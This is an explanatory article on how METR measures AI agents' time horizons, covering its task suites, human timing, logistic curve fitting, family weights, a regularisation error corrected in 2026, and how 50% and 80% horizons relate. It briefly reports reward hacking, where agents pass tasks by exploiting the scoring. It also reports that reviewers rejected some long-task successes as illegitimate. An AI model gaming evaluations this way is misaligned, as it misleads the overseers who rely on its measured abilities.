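# How METR fits success curves and bootstraps uncertainty for AI time horizons

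## What a time horizon is and what data it is computed from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon to summarize how capable an AI agent is. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for instance by running commands and editing files. METR has each agent attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and relates the results to the time a skilled person needs for each task. Agents do very well on tasks that take people a few seconds and fail more often as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its predicted chance of success falls to one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest agents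 of early 2025.

The measure makes it easier to compare AI systems across many years. Tasks in a typical benchmark are roughly similar in difficulty, so early systems score near zero, later ones score near the maximum, and a comparison over many years has to use several different tests. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, explained that the team wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot systems from 2019 onwards. The time humans take to complete tasks provides that axis, in familiar units.

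### The definition

An agent's success curve p(t) gives the probability that it succeeds at a task whose human time is t. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon at level q as the value of t at which p(t) = q. Setting q = 0.5 gives the 50% time horizon, and q = 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is always shorter. The definition assumes that p(t) falls steadily as t grows, since otherwise it could equal q at several values of t.

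The probability p(t) is an average over different tasks with the same human time and over repeated attempts at each task. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

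The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, although it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. The agent's running time isn't used in the calculation. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

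METR uses "human time" to mean the time a task takes a competent professional who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small set of issues from METR's own code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to two hours of work for a newcomer, which someone familiar with the project might do in minutes. It also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on, and METR has found quite different horizons in other domains.

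### One row per run

A time horizon is computed from a table in which each row records a run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task. The rows below use real tasks and times from Kwa and colleagues, but the agent and its results are invented.

| Agent | Task | Family | Run | Result | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pick the shell script out of four file names | find_shell_script | 1 | pass | 3 seconds |
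| A | Write a script that converts JSON data | munge_data | 1 | pass | 56 minutes |
| A | Write a script that converts JSON data | munge_data | 2 | fail | 56 minutes |
| A | Speed up a trading simulation with GPU code | cuda_backtesting | 1 | fail | 8 hours |

Human time is a property of the task, so it is the same on every row for that task, whichever agent made the attempt. METR uses the agent's release date only to plot horizons over time, not to fit the curve.

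A task family is a group of similar tasks, such as building 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 crosswords. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so ten tasks from one family provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. The family column lets the analysis account for this.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that each agent typically gets eight runs per task, as in the original paper. For newer evaluations, METR launches six runs per task and reports a total of about 1,000, close to the 972 that six runs on each of the suite's 162 longer tasks would give. The counts sometimes vary slightly, for instance when the infrastructure breaks during a run.

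The result column records only a pass or a fail. Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. Others produce a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, and for these METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. A score below the threshold counts as a failure even if the agent made substantial progress, and Kwa and colleagues note that this affects the most difficult tasks most. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the result.

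### The tasks

METR has used three versions of its task suite. The first, TH1, came out with the original paper in March 2025 and had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. TH2 followed in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer capability evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. METR has published the run data for TH1 and TH1.1, and Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis uses the TH1.1 data.

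The 228 tasks of TH1.1 fall into 79 families, which contain between 1 and 20 tasks each. They come from three sources.

| Source | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | about 1 to 30 seconds | single steps in a programmer's work, such as choosing a file or completing a line of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | about 1 minute to just under 30 hours | software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
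| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 5 | 8 hours each | open-ended machine-learning research engineering |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take humans about a minute, and the oldest systems fail all tasks of that length. GPT-2, from 2019, can do some of the SWAA tasks. In one SWAA task, the agent has to choose which of four files, including one named credentials.txt, most likely contains a password.

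For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues list examples from the original suite:

- At 1 minute, the agent looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- At 9 minutes, it finds and fixes an error in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation.
- At 56 minutes, it writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from sample files.
- At 8 hours, it rewrites parts of a tool that tests trading strategies so that they run on a graphics processor, with a thirtyfold speed-up as the target.

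The same authors judge that tasks begin to resemble the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project at about ten minutes, and could be small paid projects on their own at about an hour. In one RE-Bench task, the agent must repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) have been scrambled.

Long tasks are scarce. TH1.1 has 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, and none above 30 hours.

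### How METR sets human time

For most HCAST tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task. METR discards attempts that failed or broke the rules and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times.

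The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If two people finish a task in 1 hour and a third takes 8, the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is 2 hours, the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8. Rein told AXRP that METR chose the geometric mean because people's completion times differ by multiples, and one very slow worker should not dominate the result.

Leaving out failed attempts is harder to defend. Rein granted that a competent person's failure at a task is evidence that the task is difficult. Medical statisticians have methods for such cases (a patient who leaves a trial after two years has survived at least two years), but Rein thought these methods would need more attempts per task than METR has. In the original HCAST data, the screening kept only 286 of approximately 460 attempts.

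METR staff timed the SWAA tasks, three or four times each, with a web application that stops the timer as soon as the person answers. For RE-Bench, METR told people to get the best result they could instead of finishing as fast as possible, so there is no finishing time to measure. METR therefore assigns every RE-Bench task a time of 8 hours and uses the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours as the passing threshold.

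For tasks without enough valid human successes, METR uses an expert's estimate, which may draw on informal test runs or the known times of similar tasks. These estimates make up 29 percent of TH1.1, or about 66 tasks, compared with 21 tasks in TH1. They are most common where human attempts are most expensive, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Those are probably the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1, and if so, every longer time in the suite is an estimate. The fit treats measured and estimated times the same way. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the fit takes each human time as exactly known, although METR's own analysis suggests that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

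Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned Rein about whether time is a sensible measure of difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do it in about the time that others need to multiply two two-digit numbers, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to set expertise aside, because AI systems already answer questions that few people can answer but still struggle with ordinary errands. For someone who has the expertise, time is closer to a measure of how many steps a task requires. The data give some support for using time to measure difficulty. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their agents, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in those averages.

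### Confidence intervals, logarithms and log-odds

METR publishes each horizon with a 95 percent confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval ran from 170 to 729. METR reports an interval because the suite is a sample, and another 228 tasks of the same general kind would have produced a somewhat different horizon. A textbook 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions with fresh samples. METR cannot collect a hundred fresh suites, so it resamples the data it has, recomputes the horizon each time, and reports the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of results.

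The fit uses the natural logarithm of human time, so each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69, whether it is from 1 minute to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. The suite needs a logarithmic scale because its longest tasks take people roughly 100,000 times as long as its shortest. On an ordinary axis from zero to 30 hours, all 66 SWAA tasks would fall within the first 1/3,600 of the length, while on a logarithmic axis from one second to 30 hours they spread over nearly 30 percent of it.

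Probabilities need a similar change of scale, because a straight line drawn through them would eventually pass above 100 percent or below zero. Statisticians avoid this by using the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 80 percent the odds are 4 and the log-odds 1.39, and at 20 percent the log-odds are −1.39. The scale stretches out near certainty, so 99 percent corresponds to log-odds of 4.60 and 99.9 percent to 6.91. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line can describe them over the whole range of task lengths. METR's statistical model assumes such a line for each agent, with the log-odds of success falling at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time rises.

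## Fitting the logistic curve

The line has two unknowns for each agent, and METR estimates both from the agent's runs. Kwa and colleagues write the probability of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the agent's chance of completing it. The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β is the constant rate at which the log-odds fall.

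The equation implies that the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of human time divides the odds by 2^β. For an agent with a one-hour horizon attempting a two-hour task, a β of 1 gives odds of 1/2, or a 33 percent chance of success. A β of 2 gives odds of 1/4, or a 20 percent chance. A β of 0.5 gives a 41 percent chance, because task length matters less on a shallower curve.

The curve depends only on the ratio h/t, so it is the same whether time is measured in minutes or hours. The base of the logarithm affects β but not h. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, which makes their slopes 0.69 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

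### Maximum likelihood

METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values under which the agent's actual results would have been most probable. If a curve gives a task an 80 percent chance, a passed run has probability 0.8 and a failed run 0.2. Multiplying such numbers over all runs gives the likelihood of the curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which METR writes in this form:

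log-likelihood = Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the tasks. S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and w is a weight that depends on the task's family. Because S is a rate, a task with six runs counts as much as a task with eight.

Reversing the sign of this sum gives the log loss, so maximising the sum is the same as minimising the log loss. Log loss rises sharply when a confident prediction is wrong. A failed run adds 1.6 to it if the curve predicted an 80 percent chance of success, and 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9 percent.

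Nguyen and Fithian point out that, without the weights, this procedure is maximum likelihood for a model in which all runs are independent once the human times are known. They call that assumption "certainly wrong", since an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The fitted curve can still be a good estimate of the average success rate at each length, but ordinary regression software would report margins of error that are too small, which is one reason METR uses a bootstrap.

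METR fits each agent separately. Every term in the sum involves the h and β of a single agent, so fitting 26 agents at once would give the same answers as fitting them one by one. Adding a new agent therefore leaves the older agents' horizons unchanged, but METR must estimate each slope from one agent's results alone.

### A fit that can be checked by hand

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks eight times each, and each task is the only one in its family, so all the weights are 1.

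| Human time | Passed | Odds | Log-odds | Log of human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 of 8 | 7 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| 16 minutes | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 64 minutes | 1 of 8 | 1/7 | −1.95 | 4.16 |

Each step down the table multiplies the human time by 4, which adds 1.39 to its logarithm, and divides the odds by 7, which subtracts 1.95 from the log-odds, so the three points lie exactly on a straight line. The line crosses zero log-odds at 16 minutes, so h = 16. Its slope is β = ln 7 / ln 4 ≈ 1.95 / 1.39 ≈ 1.40.

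No other curve can do better here, because this one reproduces all three success rates exactly. The next table compares it with some alternatives.

| h | β | Predicted success at 4, 16 and 64 minutes | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 1.40 | 87.5%, 50%, 12.5% | −1.447 |
| 16 minutes | 1.00 | 80%, 50%, 20% | −1.486 |
| 16 minutes | 2.00 | 94%, 50%, 6% | −1.508 |
| 32 minutes | 1.40 | 95%, 73%, 27% | −1.667 |

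Real results scatter around the line, so no simple formula gives the best values. Instead, a computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The starting guess doesn't affect the result, because the log-likelihood for a logistic curve has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

If an agent passed every task up to 16 minutes and failed every longer one, a steeper curve would always fit better, so β would grow without limit. The horizon could then lie anywhere between 16 minutes and the next task length. This is unlikely with more than two hundred tasks, since agents fail some short tasks and pass some long ones.

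### Family weights

METR gives each task in a family of n tasks the weight w = 1/√n. The family then counts as √n tasks in total, so the largest families in TH1.1, with 20 tasks, count as about 4.5 tasks each. METR reduces their influence because an agent that happens to be good at one kind of puzzle would otherwise get credit for it 20 times.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are five tasks of 16 minutes. Four of them belong to one family, and the agent always passes them. The fifth is in a family of its own, and the agent always fails it. If the fit has only these tasks to go on, the predicted success rate at 16 minutes is the weighted average of the five results:

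- With equal weights, it is 4/5, or 80 percent.
- With METR's weights, the four related tasks count 1/2 each, and it is 2/3, or 67 percent.
- With weights of 1/n, each family counts once, and it is 50 percent.

Weighting by 1/√n is a rule of thumb between equal weights, which would suit tasks that had nothing in common beyond their length, and weights of 1/n, which would suit tasks that were nearly identical. It doesn't correspond to a single degree of similarity across family sizes. By the usual formula for correlated observations, a family of four tasks counts as two independent ones if the correlation between its tasks is 0.33, and a family of 20 counts as 4.5 if the correlation is 0.18.

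When METR dropped the weights from the TH1.1 fits, the time horizons changed by less than 10 percent, which is small compared with the width of the published intervals.

### Why a logistic curve

METR adapted the equation from item response theory, a set of statistical methods that educational testers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its standard two-parameter model is

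p = σ(b(θ − d)),

where θ is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and b is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, illustrates discrimination with two questions from a mathematics exam. Everyone can answer 3 × 2, so the question reveals little about ability. A simple proof separates the students much better, because strong ones can write it and weak ones have no chance.

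In the standard model, ability and difficulty are numbers on an arbitrary scale, estimated from the same test results. Kwa and colleagues instead set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time. Ability is on the same scale, so it becomes the logarithm of h, a time in minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian regard this anchoring to an outside scale as the key idea of METR's chart, and mention the Lexile Framework, a system for measuring reading, as an earlier example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress based on item response theory, leaves its scale unanchored. This makes it possible to merge many benchmarks, but the scores have no meaning in everyday units.

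Fixing the difficulties in advance also simplifies the calculation. In the standard model, one agent's score can depend on the results of all the others, because those results help determine each task's difficulty. METR's method avoids this dependence and needs far fewer parameters. For the 26 agents and 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analyse, the standard model has 482 parameters (one ability per agent and two numbers per task), while METR's has 52 (two per agent).

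Part of that saving comes from attaching the slope to the agent instead of the task, which the LessWrong reanalysis calls unusual in item response theory. As a result, two agents' curves can cross. Suppose agent A has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, while agent B has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5. On a one-minute task, A has a 98 percent chance of success and B has a 92 percent chance. A is more likely to succeed on every task shorter than 30 minutes, despite having half the horizon. In the standard model, the more able candidate has the better chance on every question. METR considers slopes that vary by task a reasonable alternative, but didn't test them in its 2026 review of modelling choices because they would have required too large a change to the model.

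The simplification has other drawbacks. The model treats all tasks with the same human time as equally difficult, although some are much harder for AI than others. Kwa and colleagues also give up item response theory's tools for designing tests, such as calculating how much information each task adds. Some versions of the theory include a parameter for lucky guesses, which METR sets to zero. A few SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions that an agent has a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly, but this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

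A logistic curve has only two numbers to estimate, so it can use all the tasks to locate the 50 percent point, including tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. If METR instead averaged the results at each task length, the average for tasks of eight hours or more would include just 31 tasks in TH1.1. However, results far from the horizon can shift the estimated horizon if the true success curve isn't logistic. Kwa and colleagues judged the fit on the original suite to be fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks.

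### The regularisation mistake

For about a year, METR's code did not calculate the maximum described above. As METR explained in March 2026, the code looked for the h and β that maximised

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to keep models with many parameters from fitting noise. It is easy to include without much thought, because logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn applies a penalty by default, with C = 1, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*. A larger C weakens the penalty relative to the data.

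METR's model has only two parameters per agent, so it has little need of such protection. The penalty also pulled the slopes towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that task length has no effect on success, which contradicts the premise of a time horizon. METR later concluded that this was not well motivated, and that pulling the slopes towards their average could make more sense.

In the three-task example, the penalty lowers β from 1.40 to 1.01. The predicted success rate at 4 minutes drops from 87.5% to 80%, and the rate at 64 minutes rises from 12.5% to 20%. The 50% horizon stays at 16 minutes because the results are symmetrical around that point. The 80% horizon falls from 6 minutes to 4.

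The penalty also moves the 50% horizon for stronger and weaker agents. It applies only to the slope, so the curve can still shift left or right, and its average prediction still matches the agent's average success rate. Flattening the curve therefore rotates it about a point near the middle of the data. If the agent passes most tasks, that point lies above 50%, and flattening moves the horizon towards longer tasks. If the agent fails most tasks, the point lies below 50%, and the horizon moves towards shorter tasks.

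The following table shows this calculation for two invented agents that attempt ten 16-minute tasks and ten 64-minute tasks, all from different families. The strong agent passes 90 percent of its runs on the shorter tasks and 75 percent on the longer ones. The weak agent passes 25 and 10 percent, respectively.

| Agent | Horizon | Without penalty | With C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 256 minutes | 349 minutes |
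| Strong | 80% | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Weak | 50% | 4.0 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Weak | 80% | 42 seconds | 23 seconds |

Both 50% horizons lie outside the range of task lengths, where no results constrain the curve, so a modest change in slope (from 0.79 to 0.68) changes them a lot. The strong agent's 80% horizon hardly changes, because its longer 50% horizon offsets the effect of the flatter curve. The weak agent's 80% horizon falls, because its 50% horizon is shorter and the flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon further.

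METR's real results followed much the same pattern. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. It raised the 50% horizons of strong agents, lowered those of weak agents, and had less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons, with larger distortions for earlier agents. This kind of error also makes progress look somewhat faster than it was, because it widens the gap between the horizons of early and late agents.

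METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026 by setting C to 100,000, which was simpler than removing the penalty from the code and leaves it with no practical effect. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, then METR's top performer, the estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post by a METR employee. Both figures lie well inside the corrected 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already acknowledged, but it consistently inflated the estimates for the most capable agents.

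### How to detect such an error

An earlier check had not exposed the problem. Kwa and colleagues had tried ten combinations of settings, with and without family weights and with a regularisation parameter between 0.01 and 0.2, and found that the growth trend was not sensitive to the strength of the regularisation. If that parameter is the reciprocal of C, a common convention, the range corresponds to values of C from 5 to 100 and includes the faulty setting. But the check measured the effect on the predicted date of a one-month horizon, and a trend across many agents can stay nearly the same while one agent's estimated horizon changes. The strongest agents at the time also had horizons of about two hours, and the suite had many longer tasks to constrain their curves. The distortion became important as agents' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

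The bootstrap could not reveal the mistake either, because the code applied the same penalty in every resample.

A more direct test is to run the code on data with a known answer. The three tasks above should give h = 16 minutes and β = 1.40, and a slope of 1.01 would show that the fit includes the penalty. Larger simulations can generate random passes and failures from a curve with a chosen h and β, then check whether the fit recovers those values on average. The test should include agents with horizons near both ends of the suite, because the symmetrical example gives the correct 50% horizon even when the slope is wrong.

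Another approach is to weaken the penalty by raising C until the results stop changing. In the three-task example, the slope is 1.01 at C = 10, 1.34 at C = 100, and 1.40 at both C = 1,000 and C = 100,000. If the result at the chosen C differs from the result at a much larger C, the penalty is affecting it.

Readers who have the run data and the fitted values of h and β can also check a published fit without the code. The check uses each task's observed success rate minus its predicted rate, multiplied by the task's weight. At the true maximum of the log-likelihood, these weighted differences sum to zero, and they still do after each is multiplied by the logarithm of the task's human time. Both sums are zero even when the logistic curve describes the agent badly, so a nonzero sum points to a fault in the calculation rather than an unsuitable curve. With C = 10, the differences in the three-task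 example are +0.073, 0 and −0.073. These sum to zero, but when each is multiplied by log time the sum is −0.20, because the penalised curve predicts too little success on short tasks and too much on long ones.

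## Reading off the 50 and 80 percent points

Once the fit has produced h and β, the horizon for any other success probability follows by arithmetic. The fitted log-odds at human time t are β(log h − log t). To find the time at which an agent succeeds with probability p, set this equal to the log-odds of p and solve for t:

β(log h − log t) = log(p / (1 − p))

log t = log h − (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

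t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR uses the last form. At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. At p = 0.8 it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). At p = 0.2 it equals 4, so the 20% horizon is h multiplied by 4^(1/β).

In the three-task example, h is 16 minutes and β is 1.40. The divisor 4^(1/1.40) is about 2.7, so the 80% horizon is about 6 minutes. This is plausible because the agent passed 87.5% of its runs at 4 minutes and 50% at 16. The formula also gives horizons outside the range of the data. Dividing the task length by four multiplies this agent's odds of success by 7, so its odds at 1 minute are 49 to 1, or 98%. The 98% horizon is therefore 1 minute, although the agent never attempted a task shorter than 4 minutes.

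The next table shows how many times shorter than the 50% horizon the other horizons are.

| Success probability | β = 1.4 | β = 1.0 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 9 | 16 | 39 |
| 95% | 8.2 | 19 | 40 | 135 |
| 99% | 27 | 99 | 310 | 2,100 |

### Working back to the slope

Announcements of new results usually give horizons rather than slopes, but an agent's two horizons together determine its slope. If R is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, then R = 4^(1/β), and so

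β = ln 4 / ln R.

Kwa and colleagues reported that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons on the original suite. Those ratios correspond to slopes of 1.0 to 0.77.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists pairs of horizons for more recent agents, taken from METR's TH1.1 data file as it stood in October 2026. The last three columns below follow from the formula.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β | Odds after each doubling of task length |
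|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 0.96 | × 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 0.83 | × 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 0.80 | × 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 0.77 | × 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 0.75 | × 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 0.59 | × 0.66 |

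Metavert is a secondary source, but METR's own review of its modelling choices supports the most extreme row. The review puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 76 minutes. The 80% figure includes an adjustment that raised it by 9 percent, so it was about 70 minutes before the adjustment.

A slope near 0.6 means that success declines very slowly as tasks get longer. Each time the human time doubles, Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success fall to about two thirds of what they were. On the fitted curve, its chance of success falls from 81 percent on one-hour tasks to 46 percent on 16-hour tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a slope of 0.96, falls from 85 to 29 percent over the same range.

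At a slope of 0.6, tasks must become about 100 times longer for the success rate to fall from 80 to 20 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, this range is from 70 minutes to more than 120 hours, or about three working weeks. Its predicted success rate is still 37 percent on 30-hour tasks, the longest in TH1.1, so most of the curve below 50 percent lies beyond the range of the suite.

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Their fitted curves cross at a task length of a little over two hours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher predicted chance of success on shorter tasks. But METR's 95% intervals for the 80% horizon overlap too much to tell which agent is more reliable on short tasks. They run from 27 to 170 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

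The differences between the agents' slopes may be largely noise. METR found, as did Nguyen and Fithian, that a single slope shared by all agents generally predicts held-out results better than separate slopes do. With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the agents would rank in the same order on both.

### Which pairs can be compared

The calculation works only if both horizons come from the same fit. In August 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as relayed on LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of these horizons is 5.5, which gives a slope of 0.81. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it raised the 50% estimate to 214 minutes. Dividing this by the old 80% figure would give a ratio of 8.6 and a slope of 0.65, which would make GPT-5's curve seem much shallower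 than either suite supports on its own.

Even a matched pair from TH1 isn't directly comparable with the table above, because METR published it before March 2026, while the regularisation penalty was still making every curve somewhat too shallow. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 and the original paper's range of 0.77 to 1.0 are therefore probably a little low.

Summaries of "the frontier" can also mix agents. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 put the best public 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the best 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. The 50% figure and its interval match Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% figure and its interval match Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the slope of 0.67 calculated from the two figures would not describe either agent.

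The published intervals for the 50 and 80 percent horizons don't yield an interval for the slope, β. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve in each resample, so they tend to move together across resamples, and dividing one interval's endpoints by the other's has no clear meaning. An interval for β requires the fitted slope from every resample.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

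METR obtains an agent's 50% and 80% horizons from the same two numbers, and every task in the suite influences both. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate test limited to tasks the agent can do reliably. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, warned that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at hard tasks.

In the three-task example, suppose a new version of the agent passes three more runs, either all on the 16-minute task or all on the 64-minute task.

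| Runs passed at 4, 16 and 64 minutes | 50% horizon | Slope β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 1 (original) | 16 minutes | 1.40 | 6.0 minutes |
| 7, 7, 1 | 28 minutes | 1.61 | 11.8 minutes |
| 7, 4, 4 | 41 minutes | 0.61 | 4.2 minutes |

In the last row, the new version does as well as the original on the two shorter tasks and better on the longest, but its 80% horizon falls by about 30 percent. A logistic curve can't fit the improvement at 64 minutes while staying where it was at 4, so the best fit is flatter. It predicts 81 percent success at 4 minutes, although the agent still passes 87.5 percent of its runs there. By contrast, three extra passes on the 16-minute task nearly double the 80% horizon.

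A drop in the 80% horizon from one agent to the next is therefore weak evidence that the second is less reliable. Comparing the two agents' observed success rates on the shorter tasks is a direct check. If those rates haven't fallen, the drop in the horizon comes from the fit.

Undeserved passes on long tasks distort the curve in the same way. Metavert, citing the *Frontier Risk Report*, says reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had not done the work legitimately. Any such runs that reviewers miss raise the 50% horizon and can lower the 80% horizon.

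A more flexible curve would loosen the connection. Kwa wrote that some kind of spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, would be better if METR forced it to fall as tasks get longer. METR had not done this partly because the 80% horizon began as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". METR also wanted a method that outsiders could easily understand, and the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Computing time mattered too, since reproducing the full analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

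Kwa and colleagues used the 80% horizon to check whether the growth trend depended on their choice of 50 percent. They found similar doubling times, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. This agreement means that the slopes of the success curves showed no strong trend over those years, because the 80% horizon would have grown more slowly if the curves had become steadily shallower. The 80% estimate for a single agent is less reliable, because errors in both h and β affect it. There is also a dispute about what 80 percent should mean when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

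### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Someone deciding whether to hand work to an agent may need far more than 80 percent reliability. Kwa notes that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to detect, are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. The formula gives a horizon for any such rate, and at 99 percent it is about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 3 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

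Neither number is very reliable, because small errors in the slope have a large effect so far up the curve. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, raising β from 0.55 to 0.65 lengthens the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.5, from 58 to 85 minutes, but lengthens the 99% horizon by a factor of 3.6, from 10 to 37 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the logistic shape holds up to 99 percent. Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support a confident estimate even at 95 percent.

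Observing success rates near 99 percent directly would be better, but Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. With only 30 tasks, each attempted once, an agent with a true success rate of 98 percent, too low to qualify, would still have a 55 percent chance of passing them all. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to 0.2 percent. The agent would fail about six of the 300 on average, compared with three for an agent at 99 percent, so even 300 tasks would distinguish the two only roughly.

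TH1.1 is far short of that. If each band covered a fourfold range of human time, the width Nguyen and Fithian use in their diagnostic charts, the suite would need nine bands and about 2,700 tasks, but it has 228.

More runs on the existing tasks would not fill the gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of runs by one agent on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent, so an eighth attempt at a task mostly repeats what the first seven showed. The tasks also have to be varied and realistic, since a uniform set might omit the kind of problem the agent would fail at in practice.

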